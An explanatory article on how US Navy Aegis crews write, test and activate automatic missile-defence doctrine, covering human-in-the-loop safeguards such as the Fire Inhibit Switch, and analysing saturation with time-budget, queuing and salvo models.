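# Saturation and non-saturation doctrine in naval missile defence: how grouped automatic engagement rules are written, tested and activated, and how they can fail

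## What saturation and non-saturation doctrine are

Many modern warships carry combat systems that can shoot down an incoming missile with little or no help from the crew. The best known is Aegis, which connects a US Navy ship's radar, computers and weapons. The crew decides in advance how much Aegis may do by itself and enters this as a set of rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. Non-saturation doctrine is for situations in which the operators have time to evaluate each possible threat. Saturation doctrine is for attacks with so many threats that they could overwhelm the operators.

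The need for saturation doctrine comes from the small size of the team that fights the ship. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), gives the reasoning of Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia. Galluch thought that a crew could deal by hand with one or two missiles. He then described a worse day, on which the ship is controlling fighter aircraft, fighting a running gun battle with patrol boats and launching its helicopter when several cruise missiles come in from different angles. Ten or twelve people are on watch, and with that much going on they can miss one. (The watch may be somewhat larger on some ships: TWZ's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* gives a range of 10 to 20.)

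### Saturation attacks and the origin of Aegis

A saturation attack sends more weapons at a defender than the defender can deal with at one time. The timing matters as much as the number. According to the U.S. Navy, the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over ten hours in 2023, all fired from Yemen by Houthi rebels. If the targets had been evenly spaced, one would have arrived about every half hour, and a watch team could have engaged them one by one. If all 19 had arrived within two minutes, the team would have had to deal with several at once.

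Anti-ship missiles made saturation the main fear in naval air defence, because even a few getting through could disable or sink a ship. In October 1967 an Egyptian missile boat sank the Israeli warship Eilat with two Soviet-designed missiles. The naval aviator George Galdorisi writes in Defense Media Network's *U.S. Navy Missile Defense* that this loss made the Aegis programme urgent. The US Navy expected the Soviet Union to fire such missiles in large numbers, mainly from bombers, and doubted its existing ships could defend against them.

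The historian Norman Friedman explains the technical reason in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*. Older ships needed a separate radar, called a director, for each target. The director had to keep its beam on the target from the defending missile's launch until it exploded, because the missile steered by the reflected energy. A ship had room for six directors at most. If five missiles approached a ship with four directors, it couldn't engage the fifth until a director was free.

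A study group under Rear Admiral Frederick Withington had already called for a radically different system in 1965. *Theater Air Defense Cornerstones* (Foard, 2000) lists fast reaction and high firepower among the design aims that came from the group's work. The Navy commissioned the first Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, in January 1983. The ship's radar steered its beam electronically, so it could search the sky and still return to each object often enough to follow it precisely. The original version could handle 128 tracks, each the system's record of one detected object's position, speed, course and identity.

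This greatly eased the limits set by equipment, but it did less for the limits of the operators. Ten or twelve people cannot weigh 128 tracks one at a time while missiles are in the air, and the definition of saturation doctrine refers to this human limit. Friedman notes that a computer holding the whole tactical picture can also work out whether a given weapon could or should be used against a given target. The Navy built its automatic rules on that ability.

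### One track, from detection to launch

Following one engagement without the rules shows what they replace. A US military specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides the work into detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and the pairing of threats with weapons, and engagement and its assessment.

Suppose a single cruise missile is flying toward a ship with no automatic rules active. The radar detects it and the system opens a track without being ordered to, but a person has to judge whether the track is real. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, points out that turbulent air or a cluttered coastline can make a radar show false objects and miss real ones.

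Command and Decision, the computer at the core of Aegis, merges reports from several sensors into one track. The track's height, speed and course help identify it, as does its response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer. The people on watch next have to decide whether it is a missile, a hostile aircraft, a friendly aircraft or an airliner, and whether their orders on the use of force allow them to shoot.

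If they do, the team has to decide how urgent the threat is compared with any others and what to use against it. In the Navy sequence that Watermolen (2025) describes in *The shield of the fleet*, operators select the weapon, and a second computer, the Weapon Control System, calculates the timing, intercept point and firing parameters.

The captain then decides whether to fire, relying heavily on the tactical action officer, who is in charge of the watch. Commander Jeremy Robertson, who commanded the Carney, told reporters that ballistic missiles had left his crew only seconds to respond and that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, Task & Purpose reported. The tactical action officer turns a key in the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware switch that otherwise stops the ship's weapons from firing even if the software orders them to, and a sailor presses the button. The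 team then checks whether the missile hit and decides whether to fire again.

Galluch had a crew run such a shot for Scharre in the training centre's simulator, and it took well under a minute. The crew had orders to target the track, however, so the time excludes most of the work of identifying it. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text for the Navy's fire controlmen, gives the whole interval from first detecting an anti-ship missile to engaging it as less than a minute. That leaves little time to spare with one missile, and when there are several, the same few people have to run the same sequence for each of them at once.

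### Doctrine statements and the three doctrine types

A doctrine statement is a rule in if-then form. Its "if" part describes a kind of track, and Montgomery lists the properties that it can use:

- position, meaning range, bearing and altitude;
- motion, meaning course, speed, whether the track is inbound and how close it will pass;
- identity and IFF response;
- category, meaning air, surface or subsurface.

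The "then" part of a doctrine statement selects an automatic response. Navies do not publish their statements, but an invented example might read, "If an air track gives no IFF response, is inbound, and is flying below a certain height and above a certain speed within a certain range, then engage it automatically." The computer checks only those conditions, so an aircraft with a broken IFF set flying low and fast toward the ship within that range would match the rule just as a missile would.

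Aegis has a manual setting, in which people carry out each engagement themselves, and three types of doctrine. The four differ in what a person must do before the ship launches a missile.

| Setting | What the system does | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object and supports the crew's work | Direct the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and fire |
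| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement | Take a positive action before firing |
| Auto-Special | Carries out the engagement, including the launch | Nothing, though a person can intervene to stop it |

Auto SM automates much of an engagement but cannot fire until a person acts, although its name suggests that no human action is necessary. General accounts of autonomous weapons tend not to distinguish between Aegis's settings. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), for instance, lists Aegis among systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, which is true when Auto-Special is active but not of Auto SM. (Scharre does not spell out which steps separate Auto SM from Semi-Auto.) A ship can also use different settings for different threats at the same time. The crew can write one statement that applies Auto SM to aircraft and another that applies Auto-Special to cruise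 missiles, for which there may be less warning, and have both active together.

Writers on autonomous weapons make the same distinction. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a human as "in the loop" when the machine performs a task and then waits for approval before continuing, and "on the loop" when the machine continues unless somebody stops it. Semi-Auto and Auto SM keep a human in the loop, while Auto-Special puts the human on it. If the operator is distracted, a ship in Auto SM holds its fire, possibly against a real missile, while a ship in Auto-Special shoots, possibly at something that is not a missile. A person on the loop also needs time to notice and correct a mistake, and there may not be much time in a missile fight.

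Scharre saw how short that time can be when Galluch's crew repeated the simulated shot with doctrine active. Semi-Auto cut the time to fire by more than half. With Auto-Special active, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the order to turn the key. In one more shot, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight, so a person could still intervene after launch, at least in the simulator and against a single track.

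The key complicates the division between in and on the loop. Auto-Special was already active when the simulated threat appeared, but nothing could fire until the tactical action officer turned the key, and he turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Montgomery concludes that the Navy, by deliberately requiring a person to act before firing, turns a system capable of on-the-loop operation into an in-the-loop one. This seems right for the practice that she and Scharre describe, but it is less clear that it would hold in a mass attack. A crew that turned the key separately for each missile would lose much of the time that Auto-Special had saved, so it would presumably leave the weapons live, and from then on the people on watch would be on the loop.

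### Packages and one-button activation

The doctrine types (Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special) describe how much the system does with one matching track, while saturation and non-saturation describe the kind of fight the crew wrote a statement for. Using non-saturation doctrine is also different from turning the automation off. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no weapons doctrine active, provided he had it ready.

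Crews can activate doctrine statements one at a time or in a package, a group of statements that come into force together. For the worst case, a flood of incoming weapons at the start of a major war, Galluch said he would have grouped his doctrine so that there was "a one-push button that activates all of them". Auto-Special is mainly used in this situation, which he called "kill or be killed". Pushing the button activates the statements but does not itself fire anything. Each statement has its own conditions and doctrine type, and what happens next depends on the tracks that meet those conditions. A package may well contain statements that still require a human action for some targets while the system fires by itself at others.

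A single button for the whole package saves the crew from choosing and activating rules one by one when it has the least time. But several rules then start operating together, perhaps for the first time outside a test. Galluch's answer was that his crew would already have tested the package and looked at how the statements overlap, meaning cases where one track meets the conditions of two or more of them.

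It is hard to judge from outside how reliable that answer is, because the public evidence is partial and mostly American. The distinction between saturation and non-saturation doctrine, as described here, rests largely on Scharre's account of one experienced captain and one simulator session, and the Navy did not let him record the exact commands. Automation of this general kind is common. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, for ships without Aegis, can either recommend when to engage or fire by itself, according to the section of the fire controlmen's text titled *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* of 2015 reported that at least 30 countries have defensive systems with human-supervised autonomous modes, and Australia, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Spain have adopted Aegis itself. Much less is public about how other navies group their rules or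 what they check before relying on them.

Accounts differ even within the US Navy. Montgomery found that operators did not trust Aegis to fire under supervision alone, partly because they did not understand how doctrine statements interact. Her main source was an interview with a former air defence instructor, so this is weak evidence about the whole fleet, but it concerns the same interactions that Galluch said crews check. It also raises the question of whether a package that a crew has tested beforehand is safe to activate all at once.

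## How a ship's crew writes, tests and activates its rules

The fullest public description of how a crew tests a package of rules comes from Scharre's visit to the Aegis training centre, where he wanted to find out whether Aegis could be a model for using future autonomous weapons safely. His host, Galluch, had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, so he knew the procedure as a captain as well as a teacher, but he also had an interest in presenting it well. It seems safest to treat his account as the procedure the Navy teaches, since we can't tell from one interview how closely each ship follows it.

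### Writing the rules before deployment

The work starts months before a deployment, when a doctrine review board of the ship's own officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis reviews the expected missions, the intelligence assessments and what it knows about the region. The board then recommends doctrine statements to the captain. Once the captain approves them, the crew has a set of statements, some single and some already grouped into packages, to use as the deployment requires.

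Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, helps explain why the board needs this kind of information. Writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which advises the Navy on combat systems, he describes doctrine as the way a combat system stores what people know before a fight: who the likely enemy is, what weapons they have and how they will probably attack. The ship's sensors cannot supply this knowledge, and Bath adds that the systems of 2020 did little to combine it numerically with what the sensors detect. A crew that wants an intelligence report to affect how the computer treats a contact therefore has to write that effect into a rule.

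According to Montgomery, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet before a deployment, then writes general statements and statements for particular threats. Some statements direct the radar to concentrate on certain sectors. The crew should revise its statements when the ship moves to another region. Scharre gives the example of a destroyer in the Western Pacific, which might need different statements from one in the Persian Gulf because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ.

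The rest of the information the board needs comes from the ship's technical manuals. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires one volume to give senior personnel information for developing ship doctrine. The volume must describe what the combat system can do against each category of threat in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. It must cover different weather, sea states and land backgrounds, and the reduced performance to expect when equipment is not fully working. With a narrow exception, it may not recommend how to use the system in a tactical situation, so the ship must choose its own rules using the engineers' figures. This supports Galluch's account of who writes the rules, though it is only a requirement on paper. *Battle Orders*, a slide from a Navy course, also cautions captains that the manual for a class of ships will not always match their own ship exactly.

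Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the numbers. Suppose intelligence puts the local missiles at 550 knots and the only other low-flying traffic is helicopters at 150. A rule that engages low, inbound tracks with no IFF response could set its speed threshold well above the helicopters and well below the missiles. Now suppose a neutral air force in the region flies jets low over the water at 500 knots, and they do not answer the ship's IFF. A threshold of 525 knots still separates jets from missiles, but a jet in a shallow dive could exceed it and a missile that slowed in a turn could fall below it. The board could raise the threshold to reduce the risk of engaging a jet, which would increase the risk of failing to engage a missile, or lower it and accept the opposite risk. It could also limit the rule to a sector that the jets do not use, but a jet that strayed into that sector could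 still be engaged.

Because the crew writes these rules, an outside reviewer who examines the system before purchase sees only part of what will later control the weapons. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon system is in service, and it wants certification before the government awards a contract. This seems half right for Aegis, because certification at that stage could cover the software that runs the rules but not the rules themselves, which the crew writes later and may rewrite when the ship moves to another region. In Galluch's description, only the people who wrote a package and their captain check it.

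### Grouping the statements and checking how they overlap

Besides the package that activates everything, a crew can prepare smaller packages for less serious threats. Galluch told Scharre that his crew had examined the overlaps between statements, what the statements would do together, and whether the ship would get the defence the crew expected.

Overlapping statements can undo a decision that the crew made on purpose. Suppose one statement applies Auto SM to aircraft with no IFF response, because the captain wants a person to approve every shot at an aircraft, and another applies Auto-Special to anything that comes in low and fast. An aircraft that comes in low and fast with no IFF response meets both conditions. If the second statement prevails, the ship will fire at that aircraft without approval, although each statement looks sensible on its own. Scharre does not explain which statement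 prevails in such a case, or how a crew finds the overlaps.

A crew can look for overlaps between rules by comparing their conditions on paper, but it probably has to run the package against simulated attacks to judge whether the rules together defend the ship. The number and variety of those attacks would matter a good deal, because a package that copes with six missiles from one direction may not cope with six from three directions. Galluch's statement that his crew had tested its package is evidence that such checks happen, but it gives little indication of how demanding they are.

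Montgomery gives some reason for doubt. The instructor she interviewed had taught air defence at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers from 2016 to 2018 and had also been the combat systems officer of an Aegis destroyer, a post whose holder would presumably sit on the review board. Her finding that operators did not fully understand how the statements interact does not contradict Galluch's account, since a board may understand its package well while the sailors at the consoles do not. That would still be a problem, because those sailors have to recognise within seconds that an automatic engagement is not what the captain intended.

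Any such check also holds only for the equipment and software the crew used. In 2020 Bath described a planned move from Aegis Baseline 9 to the next generation, Baseline 10, with a more sensitive radar and upgraded missiles and decoys. The Navy also had a separate programme for making urgent changes between generations. A more sensitive radar can pick up objects that the old one missed, so an unchanged statement may match tracks that it never matched before, and the crew would have to test it again. Upgrades may also have changed details of the system that Galluch described in Scharre's 2018 book, including the single button.

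### The Fire Inhibit Switch and the test in theatre

When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests its weapons doctrine again, which Galluch says is the first thing it does there. The test is meant to find out whether anything in the local environment would make the system fire in peacetime. It requires real traffic and real radar conditions, so the crew has to activate rules that can order a launch while the ship carries live missiles and airliners may be overhead.

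The Fire Inhibit Switch makes this safe. Inserting the key turns on a red light. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. While the light is red or the key is removed, the hardware disables the ship's weapons. Galluch told Scharre that in this state "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick".

The switch is independent of the software because it withholds the voltage the launcher needs to fire. During the test, Command and Decision may match an airliner to an Auto-Special statement and order a missile launch, but the launcher has no power to carry out the order. Neither a badly written statement nor a bug in the program that processes it can change this. A test mode inside the software would offer weaker protection, since the crew would be relying on the program to block launches while testing whether it works correctly.

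With the switch at red, the crew can watch which tracks the system would have engaged. If these include a scheduled flight or a coastguard helicopter, the crew would presumably rewrite the rule and repeat the test, though Scharre does not describe what happens after a failure. A test with no matches may be weaker evidence than it seems. As a rule of thumb, when an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so a thousand tracks without a false match would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. The tracks are also not really independent. The same airliners fly the same routes every day, so a week of quiet traffic mostly repeats the first day's evidence, and the aircraft most likely to cause an accident is one that does something unusual.

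The test in theatre also cannot show whether the package would stop a raid, because peacetime traffic contains no incoming missiles. It can only reveal rules that would fire when they shouldn't.

The switch is also limited in a fight because it applies to all of the ship's weapons together. If the system starts to engage a friendly aircraft while missiles are approaching, turning the key back to red would prevent the mistaken launch but also every necessary one. A captain could accept that in a lull but hardly during a saturation attack.

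Montgomery also describes the switch, and adds that crews write a requirement for human action into the doctrine statements themselves, which makes the hardware a second barrier. She cites Scharre's book on the switch, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Her interviews are better evidence for the attitude behind it, that the decision to use lethal force belongs to a person, particularly the commanding officer.

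### Who may activate the rules, and when

According to Scharre, only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless a written order in the ship's official orders predelegates the decision to the tactical action officer. *Battle Orders* fits this account. It lists the captain's philosophy for fighting the ship and the selection of equipment modes among the topics a captain's orders should cover, and it raises the question of how much latitude the tactical action officer should have in releasing weapons. If that officer activates an Auto-Special statement, the captain's authority has passed to the officer through the written order and to the computer through the approved statement.

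The rule keeps the decision with experienced people. Galluch had served for eighteen years, including on three other Aegis ships, before he took command of the Ramage. In the Army's Patriot missile crews in 2003, a comparable decision could be left to a lieutenant who had just finished training.

Galluch was also reluctant to use the authority early. He thought a ship should have no weapons doctrine active unless it expects a fight, and he spent months in the Gulf without any, which was normal practice for him. He described captains as constantly weighing their readiness to fire against the chance of an accidental launch. Even flawed rules cannot cause such a launch while they are inactive. He thought a ship gave up little by waiting, because a crew can fire within seconds even in manual mode, and needs only seconds to activate statements it has already built and tested.

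The argument works if the ship gets some warning. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, although the United States was not at war with Iraq. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, concludes from that attack that a ship needs an instant response even in peacetime. Montgomery makes a similar point with a fictional destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The crew has turned the firing key off and set Aegis to wait for permission, as is usual in peacetime. When the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds from hitting the ship. Montgomery was criticising a habit she knew from standing watch on an aircraft carrier in the Strait of Hormuz, under rules of engagement nicknamed "disciplined restraint".

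She invented the scenario and chose a time that no crew could beat, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. To use an inactive package, the crew has to recognise the attack, activate the package and turn the key. If those steps take longer than the first missiles take to arrive, the package can help only against later ones. A captain can avoid this by activating it earlier, as tension rises, and Galluch's practice allows for that. But the captain then has to judge when a fight is likely enough, and activating early exposes local air traffic to the package for longer.

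The crew remains involved in the engagement after activating the rules. Scharre has objected to the argument that Aegis already amounts to an unsupervised weapon. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he says that the real equivalent would be to put the ship in Auto-Special, turn it toward enemy territory and have everybody get off. Galluch's demonstration showed what a crew does when it stays on board.

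### The demonstration in the simulator

Galluch played the captain in the simulated shots, and qualified sailors sat at the same kind of terminals they would use at sea. In manual mode, three sailors worked out the firing solution and called out each step as they finished it, all in well under a minute. Semi-Auto took less than half as long. Scharre gives no time for Auto SM. With Auto-Special, he counted "only a handful of heartbeats" between the order to turn the key and a sailor's report that the missiles had launched.

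These measurements are rough. The team took only one shot in each mode and always moved from less automation to more, so it had the most practice by the time it reached the fastest mode. It had no other emergency to handle, and the times leave out most of the work of identifying the track, which probably shortens the manual time most. A more demanding situation would slow Auto-Special less, because the computer only compares the track with conditions that the crew chose earlier. The real difference in speed may therefore be larger than the one Scharre saw, although the quality of the automatic decision to fire would depend on those conditions.

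In the final shot, aborting the missile took one button and a few seconds. The abort partly makes up for the limits of the Fire Inhibit Switch, because it stops one missile and leaves the rest of the defence running. To use it, someone has to notice the mistake and pick out the right missile before it reaches its target. This was easy with one missile in the air and a captain who had planned the abort. It would be much harder with a dozen missiles flying at targets on several bearings, and there might be no time if the target were close to the ship.

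Scharre left thinking that the crew did not trust the automation and that this distrust was intentional. He had expected the sailors to sit back once Auto-Special was on, but he saw an officer with a hand on the key. This is good evidence of how the Navy trains crews to treat the system, but weaker evidence about saturation, because every shot he describes was against one track and none involved the one-button package. A host showing a visitor how carefully his service handles its weapons would also be likely to choose this kind of demonstration.

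### The Ship Self-Defense System and other navies

According to its engineers, the Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy uses on aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, also began as a doctrine-controlled system. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) describe a June 1993 test aboard USS Whidbey Island in which the prototype combined radar, infrared and electronic-warfare measurements into one picture and connected them to short-range missiles and a gun. Whitely writes that this prototype let the tactical action officer select and control the engagement doctrine. In the later system, operators enter the parameters for semi-automatic and automatic engagement before an attack, then monitor the doctrine and its changing status while the system computes the engagements.

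Whitely illustrates the intended use with an imagined night attack on three amphibious ships. Their commander has had them practise their quick-reaction doctrine routinely during the deployment. Earlier that evening, before the attack, the tactical action officers enter self-defence rules that take account of the threat, the risk that the ships will interfere with one another, and the commander's instructions. An aircraft leaves the commercial traffic and is reclassified from assumed friendly to assumed hostile, then to hostile once it has released missiles. The officers engage first in semi-automatic mode and switch to fully automatic for the last kills. One ship, outside the data network, survives because its system reacts automatically to a missile that has got past the other defences.

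The story comes from a planning document, so it is evidence of what the designers had in mind, not of what crews do. It differs from Galluch's account in that a commander responsible for several ships influences which rules the officers enter, and they enter them hours before the fight, whereas an Aegis board starts months before. This could reflect a real difference between the two communities, or the story may leave out earlier preparation.

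The engineers also describe a safeguard that no doctrine review could provide, which is a check that a track is real before the system fires at it automatically. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, explain that the average time between false engagements has to be "many, many years". Radars near a coast pick up a lot of stray contacts, however, and sometimes a few of them line up by chance and look like an approaching missile. When the system opens a track, it therefore receives a score based on how often such conditions would produce a false one:

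score = log₁₀(1/*E*)

Here *E* is the expected number of false tracks per hour. One false track in 10,000 hours gives a score of 4, and one in 100 years gives nearly 6. If the track meets the criteria for automatic self-defence and its score is high enough, the system engages. If the score is too low, the system waits for more radar contacts. For each new contact it calculates the probability that a stray one has fallen in the right place by coincidence:

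*P* = 1 − (1 − *A*/*G*)^*N*

*A* is the size of the window in which the system accepts a contact as part of the track, *G* is the size of the whole self-defence region, and *N* is the number of contacts in that region per radar scan. If the window is a thousandth of the region, the probability of a coincidence is about 2% with 20 contacts per scan and about 18% with 200. A new contact is therefore much weaker evidence in a cluttered sky than in a clear one, and the system may need several more contacts before it can fire.

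This protects a ship against firing at nothing, but slows its response somewhat. It does not prevent the ship from firing at a real aircraft that fits the rule, because an airliner produces as solid a track as a missile. To tell them apart, the crew still relies on the identification process and on the conditions it wrote. It also has to write those conditions for its own ship. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lists six variants of the current system, each with its own combination of sensors and weapons for a particular class of ship, so rules that worked on a carrier would need to be tested again on an amphibious ship.

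Several allied navies also operate Aegis, and Whitely traces many of the technical concepts in the Ship Self-Defense System to a study that American engineers completed with a NATO consortium in 1991. But the equipment determines little of the procedure that Galluch described, apart from the Fire Inhibit Switch. The US Navy chose to have a review board, to give the captain sole authority, and to sail for months with no doctrine active. Another navy with the same consoles could let a junior officer activate the rules, or leave them active all the time.

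John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents for the US Army, told Scharre that he expected Russian forces to favour lethality over safe use. He based this on the Russian army's history and tolerance of casualties, not on knowledge of how Russian warships set their rules.

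## When an attack exceeds what operators can handle

Crews have only a short time to apply their navy's rules, and saturation begins when the engagements a ship needs to make no longer fit into that time. The limit depends on how long the ship has before impact, how long each engagement takes, and how many engagements can run at once. The real values are secret and differ from ship to ship, so the evidence here comes from calculation and simulation. It is better for showing how the limit changes than for locating it on any particular ship.

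### A time budget for one ship

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A ship's radar stands 16 m above the sea, and several missiles fly straight at the ship at 300 m/s, 5 m above the water. They come over the horizon together, the radar detects them at once, every engagement succeeds, and the crew can go on engaging until the moment of impact. A standard approximation, which allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, gives the distance at which the missiles come into view, with heights in metres:

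distance in km = 4.12 × (√16 + √5) ≈ 26

At 300 m/s, the missiles cover that distance in about 86 seconds.

Suppose that the crew deals with one missile at a time. If each engagement takes 50 seconds, the crew completes one, and the second would end 14 seconds after impact. If each takes 20 seconds, it completes four. Two missiles are therefore enough to saturate the slower crew, and five the faster one. (Neither time is a measurement, though a reduction of this size is in line with what Scharre saw in the simulator.)

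Only completed engagements count, so some improvements gain nothing. Raising the radar to 25 m would give the crew about 99 seconds, just short of the time needed for a fifth 20-second engagement. If the incoming missiles flew twice as fast, the crew would have about 43 seconds, enough for two engagements at the faster pace and none at the slower one.

### Where faster decisions stop helping

A real ship can start a new engagement before the previous one ends. The crew can decide about another target while an interceptor is in flight, so the limit may be the equipment.

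Suppose now that the crew still decides about one target at a time, but the ship has four guidance channels, each able to guide an interceptor to one target. Each flight occupies a channel for 20 seconds, and the 86 seconds are as before. (In reality the later flights would be shorter, because the missiles would be closer.)

| Decision time per target | Engagements completed in 86 seconds |
|---|---|
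| 20 seconds | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 6 |
| 5 seconds | 13 |
| 1 second | 16 |
| None | 16 |

Reducing decision time from 20 seconds to 5 more than quadruples the number of engagements, but reducing it from 1 second to zero adds none, because the four channels can start a new engagement only every 5 seconds on average. With eight channels, a crew that decides in 1 second could carry out about 30 engagements, but a crew that takes 5 seconds could still carry out only 13.

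Other equipment can set the limit too. A launcher that released one interceptor every three seconds, and fired two at each target, could start a new engagement only every six seconds, however many channels were free. If the interceptors needed guidance only for their last few seconds, the channels would matter less and the launcher or the supply of missiles would matter more. Automatic fire therefore helps most when the crew limits how fast the ship can engage, and it removes human judgement for little benefit when the limit is the equipment.

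### Why the threshold is abrupt

So far the missiles have all appeared together. Ma, Wu and Liu (2022), in *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory*, consider a continuing stream and treat the ship as a service counter. Missiles arrive at random intervals, each of the ship's fire units takes a random time to intercept one, and a missile gets through if its time runs out while it is still waiting. For one ship, the probability of this is

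*P* = *C* × e^(−(*m*μ − λ)*W*)

where λ is the number of missiles arriving per second, *m* the number of fire units, μ the number of interceptions per second by each unit, *W* the longest time a missile can wait, and *C* the probability that a new arrival finds every unit busy. The illustrative ship has four units that take 20 seconds on average, and it has to start each engagement within about 66 seconds if the interceptor is to arrive in time. The formula then gives these results:

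| Average gap between missiles | Share that the ship engages too late |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.02% |
| 8 seconds | 0.2% |
| 6 seconds | 7% |
| 5.5 seconds | 24% |
| 5 seconds or less | Rises for as long as the attack lasts |

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the launch rate. Penetration hardly changed at first, then climbed steeply once the rate passed a critical value. When the rate was well below that value, intercepting faster brought little further benefit.

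Their claim about cooperation between ships is less convincing. They report that four ships sharing their targets needed only four fire units each, taking 88 seconds per interception, to match ships that worked separately with seven units taking 60 seconds. But the four cooperating ships could together intercept only one missile every 5.5 seconds, while missiles arrived roughly every 2 seconds from the four directions combined. The formula seems to count each ship's full capacity separately against every direction. The single-ship result doesn't depend on this, but it assumes a steady stream of missiles, and a real raid may end before the queue has time to grow.

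The best-known model of the threshold in naval warfare is simpler still. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, developed it at the Naval Postgraduate School to compare the value of different features of warships. In *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992), he treats an attack as a single pulse:

Δ*B* = (α*A* − *b*₃*B*) / *b*₁

Here *A* is the number of attacking units and α the number of well-aimed missiles that each one fires. *B* is the number of defending ships, *b*₃ the number of missiles that each ship can destroy, and *b*₁ the number of hits that put one ship out of action. The result, Δ*B*, is the number of ships put out of action, which cannot be less than zero or more than *B*.

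Suppose that two ships can each destroy eight missiles and that two hits disable a ship. If four attackers fire four missiles each, the defenders destroy all 16. A fifth attacker increases the attack by a quarter, to 20 missiles, and four now get through, enough to disable both ships.

Part of this abruptness comes from Hughes's assumption that the defence destroys every well-aimed missile until it is saturated, after which every further one hits. Real interceptors sometimes miss. A formula in Hong's *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (2026) gives the expected number of missiles that get through when a defender fires all its interceptors in one salvo. With 16 interceptors that each hit 80% of the time, spread as evenly as possible, an average of 0.3 missiles get through out of 8, 3.2 out of 16 and 7.2 out of 20. The change at saturation is therefore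 less abrupt than in Hughes's model. Between 8 and 16, each extra missile adds about 0.36 to the expected number that get through, while beyond 16 each adds a full one because no interceptor is left for it.

Losses make the bend sharper again, because a disabled ship no longer helps to defend the others and the next salvo meets a weaker defence. Models of continuous gunfire, without missiles, also have steep thresholds. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) works through one such model, in which each side's losses depend on the size of the other. If units on both sides are equally effective, a force of 100 completely destroys an enemy of 99 but loses to an enemy of 110, which has about 46 units left.

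Some evidence suggests that such simple models resemble real fighting. According to Hughes, Thomas Beall applied related equations to 14 battles from the two world wars and found them a fair representation when he put in what had actually happened, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. No model could have predicted the battles without that information. Jeffrey Cares compared the missile version with 275 battles in a Navy wargame, which is itself a model. The equation did reasonably well, but the wargame's ships sometimes duplicated their targets and wasted missiles in ways it left out. The equation is probably a good guide to why a defence collapses, but not to how many missiles would overwhelm a given ship.

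Average performance can hide saturation. Imagine a ship that can stop 16 missiles in a raid and faces nine raids of 10 and one of 26. The average raid is under 12 missiles, well within capacity, and the ship stops 91% of the missiles overall. It stops every missile in the nine smaller raids but only 62% in the largest, when ten get through. A trial with only small raids would not reveal this failure. Poulos (1994), in *An Anti-Air Warfare Study for a Small Size Navy*, lists saturation from a raid's size and coordination among the effects that often dominate when many units interact in a short time. He recommends putting several layers of defence in a missile's path. This would make performance fall more gradually as raids exceed capacity, if each layer had spare capacity of its own.

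### What automatic fire costs in missiles

A ship that has to engage quickly may also use up its interceptors quickly. It can fire two at every target straight away, or it can fire one, see whether it hit, and fire another only if it missed, which analysts call "shoot-look-shoot". *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) describes shoot-look-shoot for defence against ballistic missiles, whose long flight leaves time to look. There may not be time to look when the target is a sea-skimming missile.

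Real firing policies are not public, but one simulated example comes from a master's thesis by Sharif Calfee, then a US Navy lieutenant. In his *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (2003), the ship fires two missiles and, if both miss, two more. Each has a 70% chance of hitting. Taking that figure, and assuming 20 seconds for each flight and 5 seconds to check the result, the policies compare as follows:

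| Policy | Average missiles per target | Chance of destroying the target | Longest time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at once | 2 | 91% | 20 seconds |
| Shoot-look-shoot | 1.3 | 91% | 45 seconds |
| Two, look, two more | 2.18 | 99% | 45 seconds |

Checking the result of the first shot before firing a second (shoot-look-shoot) uses about a third fewer missiles than always firing two, for the same chance of success. A ship with 60 interceptors could engage about 46 targets instead of 30. But shoot-look-shoot occupies a guidance channel for an average of 31 seconds instead of 20, so a ship short of channels would handle about a third fewer targets in the same time. The calculation also assumes that shots succeed or fail independently. Two missiles fired together may both miss for the same reason, such as a decoy, and the second then adds less than the table indicates.

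A navy could write its automatic doctrine to fire two interceptors at a target at once, or to fire one and check the result before firing again. A shortage of time favours firing two at once. This is the right choice if the raid is the main attack, but if it consists of cheap drones sent to empty the launchers, the ship may have few interceptors left for the next attack.

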